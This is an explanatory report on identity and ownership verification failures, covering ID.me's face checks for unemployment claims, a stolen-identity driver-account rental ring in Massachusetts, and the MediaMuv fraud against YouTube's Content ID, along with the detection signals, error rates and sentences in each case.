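KHSU (2021) reported that ID.me redirected more than 70,000 people in California to video calls in January 2021. The service was available only in English and Spanish, and was harder to use without a smartphone. According to the Oversight Committee's letter, 1.4 million California accounts were frozen that month. An Oregon study found that people aged 20 and under, Spanish speakers, African Americans and Native Americans were more likely to have trouble with ID.me. Oregon could not identify the cause, which might have been face recognition, discomfort with technology or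 greater exposure to identity theft.

According to a summary by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Hall claimed "99.9% efficacy" for the one-to-one matching and said the company knew of no eligible person who had been unable to verify their identity. The 99.9% figure covers only the comparison of two faces, so it excludes people without a suitable phone or document and those who gave up in the queue. Records that the NYCLU (2024) obtained in New York show that significant numbers of applicants abandoned the process in 2021.

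Rival companies told Reuters that the selfies were unnecessary because device information, credit histories and property or utility records could verify most Americans (*Spending to fight U.S. unemployment fraud brings boost*). These companies sold competing products, and Hall replied that such methods exclude people with no credit history. Jaklitsch's stolen data would also have been more useful against a check that relied on data alone.

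The benefits are hard to measure, partly because ID.me profited from large estimates of fraud. Hall said in June 2021 that the country had lost more than $400 billion to false unemployment claims. The subcommittee called the figure baseless and compared it with the $45.7 billion in potential fraud that the Labor Department's inspector general had found by analysing claims data. ID.me responded in PYMNTS's *Congressional Committees Say ID.me Provided Inaccurate Info About Fraud* that five states credited it with helping to prevent $238 billion in fraud, and that over 80% of users finished in under ten minutes.

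California's share of that was apparently $125 billion in attempted fraud, according to ID Tech Wire. This is more than the $113 billion EDD paid in unemployment benefits in all of 2020, so it can't be read as money that would otherwise have been paid out. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, gave a more modest assessment. According to GovTech, it concluded that automated checks had substantially sped up payments and had "likely also reduced fraud" in the federal programmes. The office still recommended ending the ID.me contract and reconsidering compulsory face scans.

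### The retreat from compulsory face checks

In February 2022, after objections from Congress and the public, the IRS announced it would move away from third-party face recognition. Nearly seven million people had already given their biometric data to ID.me and the IRS. According to the Oversight Committee's letter, the agency promised an alternative to the selfie and changed its contract to require ID.me to delete existing selfies and stop its one-to-many fraud check.

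The IRS showed no sign of cancelling its $86 million contract with ID.me, and expected to keep using the company until Login.gov, the government's own sign-in service, could meet its needs. ID.me could keep biometric data it had marked as suspicious, which worried the committee because honest users had complained of false flags. The same week as the IRS announcement, ID.me dropped its selfie requirement for all government agencies. In May, senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Hall's conflicting statements, KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported.

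California also kept using ID.me, but on new terms. By 2023 claimants could refuse the selfie, and ID.me deleted the images and related biometric data after 24 hours. Deletion limits what a thief could steal from the company, but it also leaves much less to search when the same person returns a month later under another name.

California EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* (2023) reports verification outcomes for January to November 2023. Of the 692,944 people who started verification for unemployment benefits, 69% succeeded, 7% abandoned the process and 23%, or 161,044 people, were unsuccessful. ID.me's checks stopped an estimated 78,247 potential frauds. Even if that estimate is right, more than 80,000 of the unsuccessful claimants were not suspected of fraud. The imbalance was greater for disability benefits, with 95,857 unsuccessful claimants and an estimated 7,813 potential frauds. Some of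 the unsuccessful claimants may have applied successfully by another route.

The state had reason to look more closely at such numbers, because the California State Auditor (2021) had found that EDD did not assess whether its fraud tools worked and had warned that ineffective ones could delay honest claimants. For the 2023 assessment, EDD compared alerts from another vendor, Thomson Reuters, with its own final decisions on claims, but it judged ID.me's output satisfactory because the service complied with NIST's identity standard. Compliance does not measure how many impostors the service let through or how many honest people it kept out.

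EDD had selected a new identity vendor by the end of 2023, but ID.me is still used elsewhere. *Is ID.me safe?* (2026), a page from NordVPN, which sells privacy software, says ID.me is the only way to verify an identity on some federal websites and had disclosed no major data breach as of July 2026.

Document images may have become weaker evidence. In September 2026 KrebsOnSecurity (2026) described a criminal service selling images of driving licences, whose operators claimed to be taking them from "a major identity verification company" that they did not name. The number of licence records on offer grew by nearly 400,000 in one day. A stolen image of a real licence will match the state's records, which Jaklitsch's forgeries would not have done. But the photograph shows the victim, so the impostor must still pass the selfie match. Jaklitsch had no difficulty with that check because the face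 on the licence was his own.

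## Driver accounts opened with stolen identities, 2019 to 2021

In the same years that Jaklitsch used his own face to collect benefits for himself, a loose group of Brazilian nationals, most of them in Massachusetts, used a similar trick to open driver accounts with ride-hailing and delivery companies in strangers' names. They rented or sold the accounts to people who might not have qualified on their own, some because they had no right to work in the United States and others because they had disqualifying driving records.

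Terrence Dupont, an FBI special agent in Boston, set out the evidence in two sworn statements in May 2021. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint and Search Warrant* (2021) concerns one member of the group, Wemerson Dutra Aguiar. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint and Search Warrants* (2021), filed two days later, covers 18 more people, including Priscila Barbosa, who appears in much of the evidence. By then investigators had identified more than 2,000 people whose identities the group had stolen and used. Ride-hailing accounts typically rented for $250 to $300 a week, and delivery accounts for $150.

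Most of the detail about individual accounts appears only in the affidavits, which contain allegations that a court may never have tested. Most of the defendants later pleaded guilty. Only one, Thiago de Souza Prado, went to trial, and a jury convicted him on all counts in 2023. An appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States of America v. Thiago de Souza Prado* (Aframe, 2025). Its opinion names the companies that the affidavits identify only by letters: Uber, Uber Eats, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Grubhub.

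### What each check tested

To drive passengers in Massachusetts, an applicant sent the company a name, a birth date, a Social Security number, an image of a driving licence, insurance details and a photograph of their own face. Delivery companies asked for less. One required a licence number but no image of the licence, and some let people deliver by bicycle or on foot.

A contractor then checked criminal and driving records using the name, birth date and Social Security number. For ride-hailing drivers, the state's Department of Public Utilities ran a second check using much the same details plus the licence number. Both checks could show that the person with those details had a clean record, but neither involved the applicant's face, so a stolen identity with a clean record passed. The state repeated its check every six months using the same information, which would have cleared the victim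 again.

The face check compared the applicant's photograph with the one on the licence, so the group often edited the driver's photograph onto the victim's licence before submitting it. The driver's face then matched the licence, just as Jaklitsch's had matched his forgeries in California. The Justice Department's *Fourteen Brazilian Nationals Charged with Identity Theft* alleges that the victims' details got the accounts through the background checks, while the edited photographs were meant to defeat the companies' face recognition.

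At least one ride-hailing company also asked drivers for a new selfie from time to time and compared it with the profile and licence images on file. This can catch a driver who has borrowed somebody else's account. But if those images have shown the impostor from the start, a new selfie will match them.

The repeated selfies seem to have caused the group some trouble. Its members charged more for an account with the renter's own face on the licence than for one that kept the victim's photograph. A renter with the cheaper kind had to resemble the victim or hold up a printout of the victim's face when the app asked for a selfie. Dupont lists the printouts among the group's attempts to get past the check but does not report how often they worked. A decent liveness check should reject a sheet of paper, so the higher price for an edited licence may roughly reflect how much the selfie check hindered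 the group.

As in California, a check against the state's licence records would have exposed the edited photographs, but Dupont does not mention one. Such a check would still have missed some accounts, which paired a victim's real licence with a driver who looked similar. In April 2019, Barbosa allegedly used the unaltered licence of a woman who resembled her to open accounts with two companies on the same day. One company's records listed the device that created the account as "iPhone de Priscila Barbosa".

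The sentencing judge increased Prado's offence level because the crime involved "sophisticated means", a legal term about how elaborately an offender carries out or hides a fraud. The scheme was still simple by the test used for the other cases here. It required stolen data, photo editing and persistence, but no knowledge of how the face recognition worked. Members also bought some software, including a program that grabbed delivery jobs ahead of other drivers. One member who tested it told the others, in substance, that anyone could use it if he could.

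### Closed accounts and an open scheme

The companies detected some of the fraud. In December 2019, a driver completed 38 trips in twelve days on an account that Aguiar had allegedly set up. The company then closed the account for suspected fraud. That same month, Barbosa told an associate that a ride-hailing company had deactivated 75% of her accounts. She suspected that the Social Security numbers on those accounts did not belong to the people on the licences.

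A single account could be detected in under two weeks. But the group treated closures as a routine expense, and replacing an account cost little. Members quoted one another prices of about $35 for a licence image, $60 for a matching Social Security number and $40 for photo editing. The materials for a replacement account therefore cost roughly $135, less than one week's rent even for a delivery account. The man who had driven those 38 trips was paying Aguiar about $250 a week, and bank records show that he kept paying until early February 2020, nearly seven weeks after the account was closed. He had presumably moved to another account.

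The group also learned from refusals. Barbosa kept spreadsheets that marked applications as approved, suspended or failed. In October 2020, a company terminated an application before the background check had finished, and one member told her he would work out what had happened so they could prevent it. In April 2020, four months after losing most of her accounts with one company, she compared tallies with an associate in California. He had created 16 accounts the day before, and she reported 21.

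### Signals in the companies' and the bank's records

The affidavits describe many links between the accounts. Investigators had search warrants and could read the group's messages, but several of the most informative links came from data that a company or bank already held.

| Signal | Who held it | Who could have joined it up |
|---|---|---|
| One stock photograph of a licence resting on a wallet, with a different licence edited into it for each of more than 30 accounts | A ride-hailing company | The same company, by comparing the images |
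| More than 180 other accounts linked to a device that had created accounts for Aguiar | The same ride-hailing company | The same company, by comparing device records |
| Ten accounts in ten names, all created from one home internet address in October 2020 | A delivery company | The same company, by comparing addresses |
| $43,500 paid to an account that made no deliveries | Another delivery company | The same company, by comparing payments with deliveries |
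| $201,940 paid into Barbosa's bank account for trips under at least 68 other names | Each company held its own payments, and Bank of America held them all | The bank alone, or any company that paid several of the names |

A single company held four of these five signals and could combine them without anyone's permission. Dupont does not report when the companies noticed the links, and some may have found them only after they began investigating the group. But the records existed, and the companies later produced counts of the matching photographs and linked accounts.

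The ten accounts from October 2020 are probably the clearest example. Their profile and licence photographs showed only two people. Linking the accounts by internet address would have found the cluster, as would a one-to-many comparison of the faces. Two accounts with a ride-hailing company came from the same internet address, but connecting them to the ten would have required the two companies to share data, unless they belonged to the same corporate group, as Uber and Uber Eats do.

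Investigators also found one member's photograph on the licences for at least 19 accounts, under at least 11 names. At a delivery company, seven accounts were linked to the same car. A shared car is weaker evidence than a shared photograph, because the companies did not require drivers to own the vehicle they used, and Dupont notes that many honest drivers use one registered to somebody else.

The payments into Barbosa's account averaged just under $3,000 per name over about a year and a half, so each "driver" could pass for somebody who worked occasionally. The number of names gave the arrangement away. A couple might well have their earnings paid into a shared account, and perhaps a family would, but 68 people would not. The names generally appeared on the statements along with the payments. Another member's account at the same bank received payments in at least 53 other names.

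It is hard to tell whether Bank of America noticed. American banks must report suspicious activity to the government and may not disclose that they have done so, so a bank's silence doesn't show that it missed something.

Two other organisations saw applicants to several companies, though neither was well placed to recognise the scheme. The background-check contractor worked for all five companies in the affidavits, but the details it checked were different for every victim. The Department of Public Utilities had the licence numbers of drivers for both ride-hailing companies, but an honest driver might easily work for both.

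### Bonuses for drivers who did not exist

The account with no deliveries existed to collect referral bonuses. The companies sometimes paid drivers a bonus, which could exceed $1,000, when someone they had recruited completed a set number of trips. Members of the group used false accounts to refer other false accounts. The account that received $43,500 between January and May 2020 was in a victim's name and linked to Barbosa's bank account.

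An image Barbosa sent to the group's WhatsApp chat in August 2020 suggests a much larger total of $194,800 for 487 referrals, or $400 each. The Record's *Brazilian gang defrauds Uber, Lyft, DoorDash using GPS spoofing and stolen IDs* identifies the paying company as DoorDash. The affidavit describes the same company as the one that did not ask for an image of the driving licence. The easier application may have made DoorDash a more attractive target, although the size of its bonuses would be reason enough.

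The day after Barbosa sent the image, another member posted an email from the same company, addressed to one of the identity theft victims. It apologised for "mistakenly" deactivating the account "for referral fraud". The company had closed a false account for roughly the right reason and then reversed the decision.

Dupont does not explain what prompted the reversal. The company might have reviewed the account in isolation and found a real name, a valid Social Security number and a clean record. Or it might have discovered that one of its rules was blocking honest drivers and reopened a batch of accounts. Either way, the company would have recorded the reversal as the correction of a false rejection, when it was really a false acceptance. An operator who used such records to judge its fraud rules would have concluded that they were too strict.

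### Tax forms and Uber's investigators

Some victims learned from tax forms that strangers were driving in their names. US companies report contractors' pay to the Internal Revenue Service on Form 1099 and send the contractors copies. Because the accounts carried the victims' Social Security numbers, the companies reported the drivers' earnings as the victims' income. One victim received a form for earnings from a ride-hailing company they had never worked for.

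A victim's complaint about such a form is a reliable confirmed outcome, since people know whether they have driven for Uber, but it comes late. The companies send the forms early in the year after the work, so if the group began using a victim's identity in January 2019, the victim might have heard nothing until 2020. Dupont also alleges that the group tried to divert the forms from the victims. On its page for victims, *U.S. v. Wemerson Dutra Aguiar and U.S. v. Priscila Barbosa, et al*, the Justice Department recommends ordering the tax agency's wage and income transcript, which lists any forms issued in a person's name.

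Group members who delivered alcohol photographed customers' licences on the pretext of checking their ages. According to the same page, customers need not allow this. Two men together allegedly sent Barbosa more than 225 licence images within a few months, at least some of them from such deliveries. Other images came from the dark web, from traffic accidents (some of which members allegedly caused on purpose) and, in Prado's case, from a nightclub and the employee records of a painting company he had once owned.

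The case seems to have reached the FBI through Uber. A spokesperson told The Record in 2021 that the company's Global Investigations team had discovered the scheme the previous year, notified the FBI and then tracked the group in real time to help map its network. Vince Lisi, a former head of the FBI's Boston office, led the team. The head of the Boston office supported this account in the Justice Department's *Revere, Massachusetts Man Sentenced in Nationwide Rideshare and Delivery Account Fraud Scheme*, thanking Uber's investigators for "rooting out this massive fraud ring" and for bringing it quickly to the bureau.

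Uber has not explained which signal first led its team to the group, so this case doesn't establish which of the links in the table works best in practice. The scheme began by January 2019, according to the Justice Department's *Nineteen Brazilian Nationals Charged in Nationwide Conspiracy to Open Fraudulent Driver Accounts*, and Uber recognised it sometime in 2020, so detection took at least a year and at most about two. The group then continued until at least April 2021, perhaps partly because investigators were watching it and gathering evidence.

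### What the members received and what the companies lost

Prosecutors said that Barbosa received more than $791,000 from the scheme and Guilherme da Silveira more than $570,000, according to Itemlive's *Revere, Saugus residents plead guilty to rideshare scheme* (2022). These figures are gross receipts, not profits. On one account, Barbosa received the company's payments and passed most of the money to the person who was apparently driving, keeping about $100 to $200 each time.

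They are not the companies' losses either, because much of the money paid for trips that somebody really drove and that passengers had paid for. After his conviction, Prado used this argument to dispute the trial judge's finding that he had caused a loss of $400,224.27. He said there was little or no loss, because customers got their rides and groceries and the companies took their share. The appeals court did not settle the point. It held that any error was harmless because the judge had made clear that the sentence would have been the same.

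Prado's argument has some force for ordinary fares, but none for referral bonuses or for what prosecutors called "ghost rides", in which software faked a phone's location so that a company paid for a trip that never happened. It also leaves out the people whose names he used, some of whom had to explain to the tax authorities that they hadn't earned the income reported for them. Nobody seems to have published the companies' total losses to the whole group.

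Harm to passengers is harder to establish. The FBI said that the group had "potentially" compromised public safety, which seems accurate. A person without permission to work may drive safely, but Prado himself had numerous disqualifying infractions and a conviction for driving after losing his licence as a habitual traffic offender. He drove under other people's names before he began renting accounts out.

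Prado received 70 months in prison, 25 months more than any of his co-defendants. Aguiar received 45 months and Barbosa three years.

Some press coverage gave the number of stolen identities, 2,000, as the number of false accounts. The number of accounts may have been higher, because one identity could support accounts with several companies.

### Accounts for rent since 2021

The Justice Department's *Leader of Nationwide Wire Fraud Scheme* (2022) describes a separate group, prosecuted in San Diego, whose leader admitted running a scheme much like the Massachusetts group's from 2018 to May 2021, using the identities of close to 100 people. All five members went to prison, for between two years and 34 months. Both groups moved from ride-hailing to deliveries in 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand for rides and increased demand for deliveries. Outside the United States, London's transport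 authority temporarily took away Uber's licence in 2019 after finding that unauthorised drivers had picked up passengers on at least 14,000 trips.

By May 2021 Lyft had begun to require a photograph of the licence and a headshot taken in real time. The live headshot makes it harder to upload an old picture of somebody else, but the check would not expose a fake licence that carries the driver's own face.

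The trade has since become quite open. For *For Sale on Facebook*, published in April 2025, the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project searched Facebook for Uber accounts and found 80 groups that dealt in driver accounts, with more than 800,000 members in total. As the researchers typed, Facebook suggested the search "uber account for rent". On April 1, after the main investigation, 70 of the groups were still active.

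The membership figure probably overstates the market, since one person can join many groups and members don't have to buy anything. One administrator ran 26 of the groups. The researchers did not contact any sellers, so they could not confirm that the accounts existed.

The prices give some reason for doubt. One seller in March 2024 offered an Uber driver account for $350, or $115 to rent it for 30 days. Aguiar had charged $2,000 to sell an account, and his group usually charged more than twice $115 to rent one for a single week. Accounts may have become much easier to obtain. Many of the sellers may also take the money and deliver nothing, a kind of fraud that drivers on forums already warn about in offers to "reactivate" closed accounts.

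Uber told the researchers that it bans people who share accounts and has "robust safeguards" to verify that the person using an account is its rightful owner. Deliveroo, a British delivery company, also said it removes such accounts and would keep strengthening its controls. Facebook's owner, Meta, did not reply to the researchers, but *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (Morris, 2025) reports that the company was reviewing the findings and would remove anything that broke its rules.

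Some of the accounts on offer may involve no stolen identity. A driver with a valid licence can open an account honestly and then rent it to someone else. The application checks correctly approve the driver, so the companies have to rely on later checks, mainly repeated selfies. A single rented account is harder to detect than the Massachusetts group's accounts because it leaves no cluster of names, faces or devices.

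The companies do not appear to have solved the problem. In June 2026 CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* reported that food delivery drivers in California were using rented or stolen accounts to avoid background checks.

Later that month Uber made its background checks on American drivers and couriers more stringent (Moon, 2026, *Uber expands US driver background checks after sexual assault lawsuits*). The change may well keep out some dangerous applicants who apply under their own names, which is what the lawsuits were about. It does very little against a borrowed identity, because Uber still searches the victim's record instead of the applicant's. It could even increase demand for rented accounts, since more people would fail the check under their own names.

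### Honest drivers who lose their accounts

Every signal in this case can have an innocent explanation, as can the shared internet addresses in ID.me's data. For example, someone who earns several bonuses in a month may just be a keen recruiter. A company that closed accounts because of a single signal would put some honest people out of work, often without anyone reviewing the case.

The more selfie checks an honest driver faces, the more likely the driver is to be wrongly rejected at least once. As an invented example, if a check wrongly rejected honest drivers once in every 1,000 attempts and each driver faced 50 checks a year, each would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful rejection that year. Among a million drivers, that would be nearly 50,000 people. In practice, the errors would probably be less evenly spread. Most drivers might never fail, while those with an old licence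 photograph or a face the software handles badly might fail repeatedly, so a second attempt would not help them much.

The real rate of wrongful removals is unknown, and no company seems to have published one. The evidence is mostly individual complaints. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (June 2026) reported that several drivers who said Uber had wrongly removed them were back on the platform after asking the television station for help. Their reinstatement suggests that at least some of the removals were mistakes, but it doesn't show that an automated identity check was to blame, since companies also remove drivers over passengers' complaints and for other reasons. It also suggests that the ordinary appeals process hadn't worked for these drivers, if it took a reporter to get their cases reconsidered.

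Drivers have begun to ask for a hearing before a company removes them, a stronger protection than an appeal. POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026), a syndicated article by the Economic Hardship Reporting Project and Capital & Main, covers this demand.

The case for this is strongest when the only evidence is a single failed selfie, which a person could often resolve in a few minutes by comparing the driver with the licence. It is weaker when a company suspects that an impostor is driving passengers, because waiting leaves that person on the road. One compromise would be to suspend the account immediately and hold a hearing soon after, though an honest driver would still lose income before the hearing.

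A hearing would also need evidence from more than one account. The victims' names, Social Security numbers and driving records were all genuine, so a reviewer who saw only one account's file could easily have sided with the fraudster. The company that apologised in August 2020 may have made this mistake. A reviewer who also saw the other accounts opened from the same phone would have had a better chance of telling a fraudster from an honest driver who shares a phone with a relative.

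## False ownership claims in YouTube's Content ID, 2017 to 2021

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007 to manage copyright. It largely accepts the ownership claims of whoever registers a song, and makes no attempt to verify them comparable to the ride-hailing and delivery companies' efforts to identify their applicants. Jose Teran and Webster Batista, who had businesses in Phoenix, Arizona, used the system to collect more than $23 million from other people's music.

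### From reference file to payment

A claimant gives YouTube a reference file, such as a copy of a recording, and states which rights they hold and in which countries. YouTube explains in its copyright transparency report for late 2023 that Content ID fingerprints the file and automatically claims any video it finds containing the same material. The claimant chooses in advance whether a claim will block the video, track its audience, or leave it up and send the advertising money to the claimant. Claimants took the money in over 90% of cases in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

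Most music carries two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and they often belong to different people. According to a preliminary draft of *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), Content ID first looks for a matching recording and, if it finds none, compares the melody, which lets it recognise cover versions.

The uploader can dispute a claim. The dispute goes to the claimant, who has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim before it lapses. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal. The claimant must then either give up the claim or file a legal request to remove the video, which can leave the uploader's channel with a copyright strike. YouTube holds the video's advertising money during the dispute and pays it to whoever wins. If the uploader doesn't dispute the claim, the claimant keeps collecting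 that money.

The matcher can detect whether two pieces of audio are the same, but the audio contains no information about who owns it. YouTube acknowledges that it is "not in a position" to decide whether a claimant holds a copyright. A stolen recording produces as good a fingerprint as a licensed one, so a more accurate matcher would only have found more videos from which Teran and Batista could collect money.

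YouTube guards against false claims mainly by limiting who can use Content ID. Only 7,626 rights holders had access in 2025, and 4,454 of them used it. Smaller labels and independent artists usually go through an intermediary, which registers their music for a fee or a share of the revenue.

### The contract with AdRev

Teran owned a small recording studio, and Batista was a musician and video director. On April 21, 2017, their company, MediaMuv, signed a contract with an intermediary that the indictment calls "A.R." Billboard's *How Did Two Unknown Latin Music Operators Make $23 Million From YouTube* (2022) identifies A.R. as AdRev, a rights management company. According to TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright, the contract described MediaMuv as the "writer, author, publisher, copyright holder and creator" of its catalogue. The wording is probably standard, but the catalogue eventually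 exceeded 50,000 titles. Taken literally, the contract meant that the company's founders had written them all, which would take 137 years at one song a day.

Teran later admitted that they had looked online for songs that were earning nothing, downloaded them and uploaded them to YouTube as their own. This required no understanding of how the fingerprinting worked. "We falsely claimed legal ownership over these songs to receive royalty payments," he said in the plea agreement quoted in TorrentFreak's *U.S. Seeks 70-Month Prison Sentence for YouTube Content ID Scammer*. At one point, between five and eight people worked for them, finding more songs.

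The scheme did require access to Content ID, which the pair got through AdRev, a company YouTube had approved. AdRev began making the first claims in early May 2017, based only on MediaMuv's written promise that it held the rights. On May 4, two AdRev executives tried to get YouTube to confirm MediaMuv's ownership in bulk, because entering the details song by song would be "too onerous". Billboard does not report whether YouTube agreed.

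Batista admitted in his plea agreement that in July he had sent AdRev and YouTube three forged contracts with companies that supposedly managed artists. Even if the contracts had been genuine, three of them could hardly have established ownership of tens of thousands of songs from several decades.

An intermediary also has a financial reason not to examine its clients too closely. Rights managers typically keep 10 to 25% of the royalties they collect, so turning away a client costs them money. AdRev's rate for MediaMuv isn't public, but Billboard estimates that even 10% would have earned AdRev over $2.3 million. When the magazine published its investigation in August 2022, nobody had accused AdRev or YouTube of wrongdoing, and AdRev said it had cooperated fully with investigators.

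Accounts differ on whether MediaMuv also obtained direct access to Content ID. Batista said in his plea agreement that YouTube had granted it, while TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* reports that the company was not a direct member of the programme. The indictment listed about $20.8 million in payments from AdRev, but the final total was $23.4 million. Direct access might explain the difference, and payments made after the period covered by the indictment could also account for some of it.

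### Songs that nobody was earning from

YouTube said in its first transparency report, which covers the first half of 2021, that Content ID is designed to handle ownership conflicts between its partners. But a conflict arises only when more than one partner claims the same work. MediaMuv mostly chose Spanish-language music that no one had registered, so there was usually no competing claim.

A lot of music seems to be unregistered. Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded copyrighted recordings to YouTube and found that Content ID flagged about 90% of those from the major labels but only about half of the rest. Much of the gap is probably music that no one had registered, although some owners may have chosen not to enforce their rights and the matcher may have missed a few recordings. The first person to register an unregistered recording would face no competing claim.

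The owners of such music would also have struggled to notice false claims. Content ID notifies the person who uploaded the video, who may be a fan. A fan who has posted an old song knows that it belongs to somebody else, so a copyright claim looks normal whoever makes it, and disputing it would mean asserting a right the fan doesn't have. The musician receives no notice about the fan's video and, without access to Content ID, can't look up who has claimed the song.

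Edgar Rueda, who managed several of the affected acts, told Billboard that MediaMuv had taken about $65,000 from one of them, Samuray. "We didn't even know there was money there," he said.

Most songs earned little. The $23.4 million averages $468 per song across 50,000 songs, or about $10 a month over four years. Some sums were much larger, such as the $132,702 that the indictment lists for an artist identified as J.L.P. But an owner who had never received YouTube royalties would not have missed either amount.

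MediaMuv often claimed ownership of an entire song, and in this respect it was less cautious than usual. People in the industry told Billboard that YouTube fraudsters commonly claim a small fraction of a song, hoping that the other owners won't notice.

### What a low dispute rate can show

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them (0.51%) and won 67.42% of the disputes. Nearly all claims are automatic, with partners making only 0.31% by hand in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

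YouTube has treated low dispute rates as a sign of accuracy. In its report for late 2023, it said uploaders were more than twice as likely to dispute manual claims as automatic ones, and it attributed the difference to years spent tuning its tools. This is a reasonable argument that Content ID identifies music correctly, since uploaders know what music is in their videos. But they often don't know who owns it, so the lack of a dispute is weak evidence that the right person is being paid.

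Even for other errors, the dispute rate gives no upper limit without knowing how many wronged uploaders bother to dispute. Successful disputes came to about 0.35% of all claims in 2025. Assume that each of these claims was wrong and that everyone who disputes a wrong claim wins. The true error rate then depends on a number that nobody has published:

| Share of wrongly claimed uploaders who dispute (invented) | Share of all claims that are wrong |
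|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 35% |

The first assumption is doubtful too, because an uploader also wins if the claimant doesn't respond. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 claims in which 21 lapsed this way.

Uploaders have reasons not to contest a claim even when they are right. Many have feared that a complaint might harm their accounts, according to TorrentFreak, and an appeal can end in a copyright strike. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in response to YouTube's first report that dissatisfied creators could not make themselves heard by leaving, because YouTube was "the only game in town".

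That first report covered January to June 2021, when MediaMuv was still collecting. It showed 722 million claims, with fewer than 1% disputed. MediaMuv's claims were too small a share of the total to change the dispute rate much, but the undisputed ones lowered it slightly, which made the system look slightly more accurate.

The audit by Arnórsson and colleagues is a better test because the researchers knew the right answer before they uploaded anything. One of their samples consisted of recordings of classical works that were out of copyright, and the recordings' licences excluded them from Content ID. Content ID flagged nearly half of these uploads, although no one should have been able to claim them. The matching was generally accurate, and the researchers attribute many of the errors to incomplete or unverified rights information. Classical music is unusually difficult because many orchestras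 record the same works, so the figure doesn't describe YouTube as a whole.

### Complaints from the first month

Many people complained about MediaMuv outside the dispute process, starting within weeks, though the dispute rate may have been low. On May 17, 2017, a user of YouTube's Spanish help forum wrote that the company was taking content from their channel and others. The Florida newspaper New Times reported that a moderator told users to file a complaint through the Content ID process. One forum thread eventually received more than 150 replies.

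A man at another rights management firm, which represented some of the victims, noticed a false claim in the same month, according to Billboard, which calls him Gabriel, a pseudonym. He first took the claim, on a client's song, for an ordinary data error. Then he looked up MediaMuv and found a disconnected phone line and a Facebook page that was two days old. On May 24 he asked YouTube to investigate the company and remove it if its claims were fraudulent. YouTube thanked him and said it would help look into it, but he never learned whether it did.

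Gabriel eventually counted hundreds of false claims on his clients' music. Each time he reported one, AdRev promised to correct the error and pay his clients what they were owed, so the complaint was treated as a resolved mistake. AdRev blamed "clerical errors" and bad data, both of which are common in this business, where two songs with the same title can get merged. In early 2018 Gabriel asked whether AdRev would ever require proof of ownership. AdRev replied that MediaMuv knew about its errors and would not repeat them. In March, an executive wrote that given the size of the catalogue compared with the number of problems, "we feel pretty comfortable".

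This was the same mistake as treating the dispute rate as a measure of accuracy. Even 500 complaints would amount to only 1% of 50,000 songs, though almost all of the songs were stolen. AdRev also heard from at least one artist directly, and Teran replied by email that MediaMuv had contracts and would discuss the matter in front of a federal judge.

Other warnings were public. An anonymous Twitter account posted about MediaMuv 342 times starting in January 2018, often tagging news outlets and the Internal Revenue Service. In April 2019, the developer of the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club* warned players that MediaMuv was falsely claiming the game's soundtrack.

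AdRev's payment records also contained a warning sign. Between 2017 and 2019, MediaMuv gave AdRev four additional account names and five account numbers, and once changed the name on its account to "Loris Cleaning". Gabriel said clients commonly change their bank details once or twice in a few years, and thought this many changes should have raised suspicion.

### The tax investigation and the sentences

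The tax agency was investigating by August 2019. What prompted the investigation is not publicly known. The tweets may have helped, or the agency may have noticed the money first, since tax forms cited in court documents reported $3.5 million for MediaMuv in 2017 and $5.07 million in 2018. The investigation eventually ended the scheme. A grand jury indicted the two men on 30 counts in November 2021, four and a half years after the first warnings. Two weeks later, AdRev paid another $285,344 into an account associated with MediaMuv.

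It is not known when YouTube or AdRev recognised the fraud, so, as with Jaklitsch, it is clearer that the response was slow than how long detection took.

Batista pleaded guilty to conspiracy and wire fraud in April 2022. Teran pleaded guilty to the same offences and to money laundering in February 2023, admitting that they had created MediaMuv to steal royalties. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, reported that they received about $23.4 million from more than 50,000 songs (*MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, 2023). A later list of the songs has over 75,000 titles.

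Teran received 70 months in prison in June 2023 and Batista 46 months that August, although Batista had reportedly started the scheme. TorrentFreak found no explanation for the difference in the court papers. It may have mattered that Batista admitted his guilt ten months before Teran did and described how the fraud worked, or that Teran, according to prosecutors, kept taking payments after the indictment. Prosecutors put Teran's personal profit at more than $6 million.

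The court also ordered the pair to pay $3,365,352.85 in restitution, a sum the prosecution and both defendants had agreed to. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*, roughly 800 artists came forward, with claims ranging from a few dozen dollars to well over $100,000. The Recording Industry Association of America claimed about $1.25 million of the total on behalf of hundreds of artists.

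Restitution therefore came to about 14% of what the two men had received. Many owners may still not have known they were victims, and others may have decided a small claim wasn't worth the paperwork. The $23.4 million is also an imperfect measure of what the owners lost. If MediaMuv had never claimed the songs, some of the advertising money would probably have gone to the people who uploaded the videos, since the owners weren't collecting it.

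### YouTube's safeguards and a new case in 2026

YouTube says a dedicated team uses automated systems and manual review to look for problematic reference files. When the team finds one, it asks the partner to review the file, and removes the file if the partner doesn't respond. This should work well for honest mistakes, such as a news channel registering public-domain NASA footage. It is less suited to a fraud like MediaMuv's, where the files were ordinary songs and the partner had already accepted the fraudster's explanations.

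YouTube also defends its limits on who can use Content ID. More than 6% of the removal requests sent through its public web form in 2025 were probably false assertions of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. Opening Content ID to everyone could do a lot of damage, because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. But the same limits prevent many owners from seeing who has claimed their music. The jazz musician Maria Schneider argued in a 2020 lawsuit against YouTube that ordinary creators had to police their own copyrights without the tools to do so. Letting owners see claims on their songs, but not make claims themselves, would ease this problem with little added risk of abuse.

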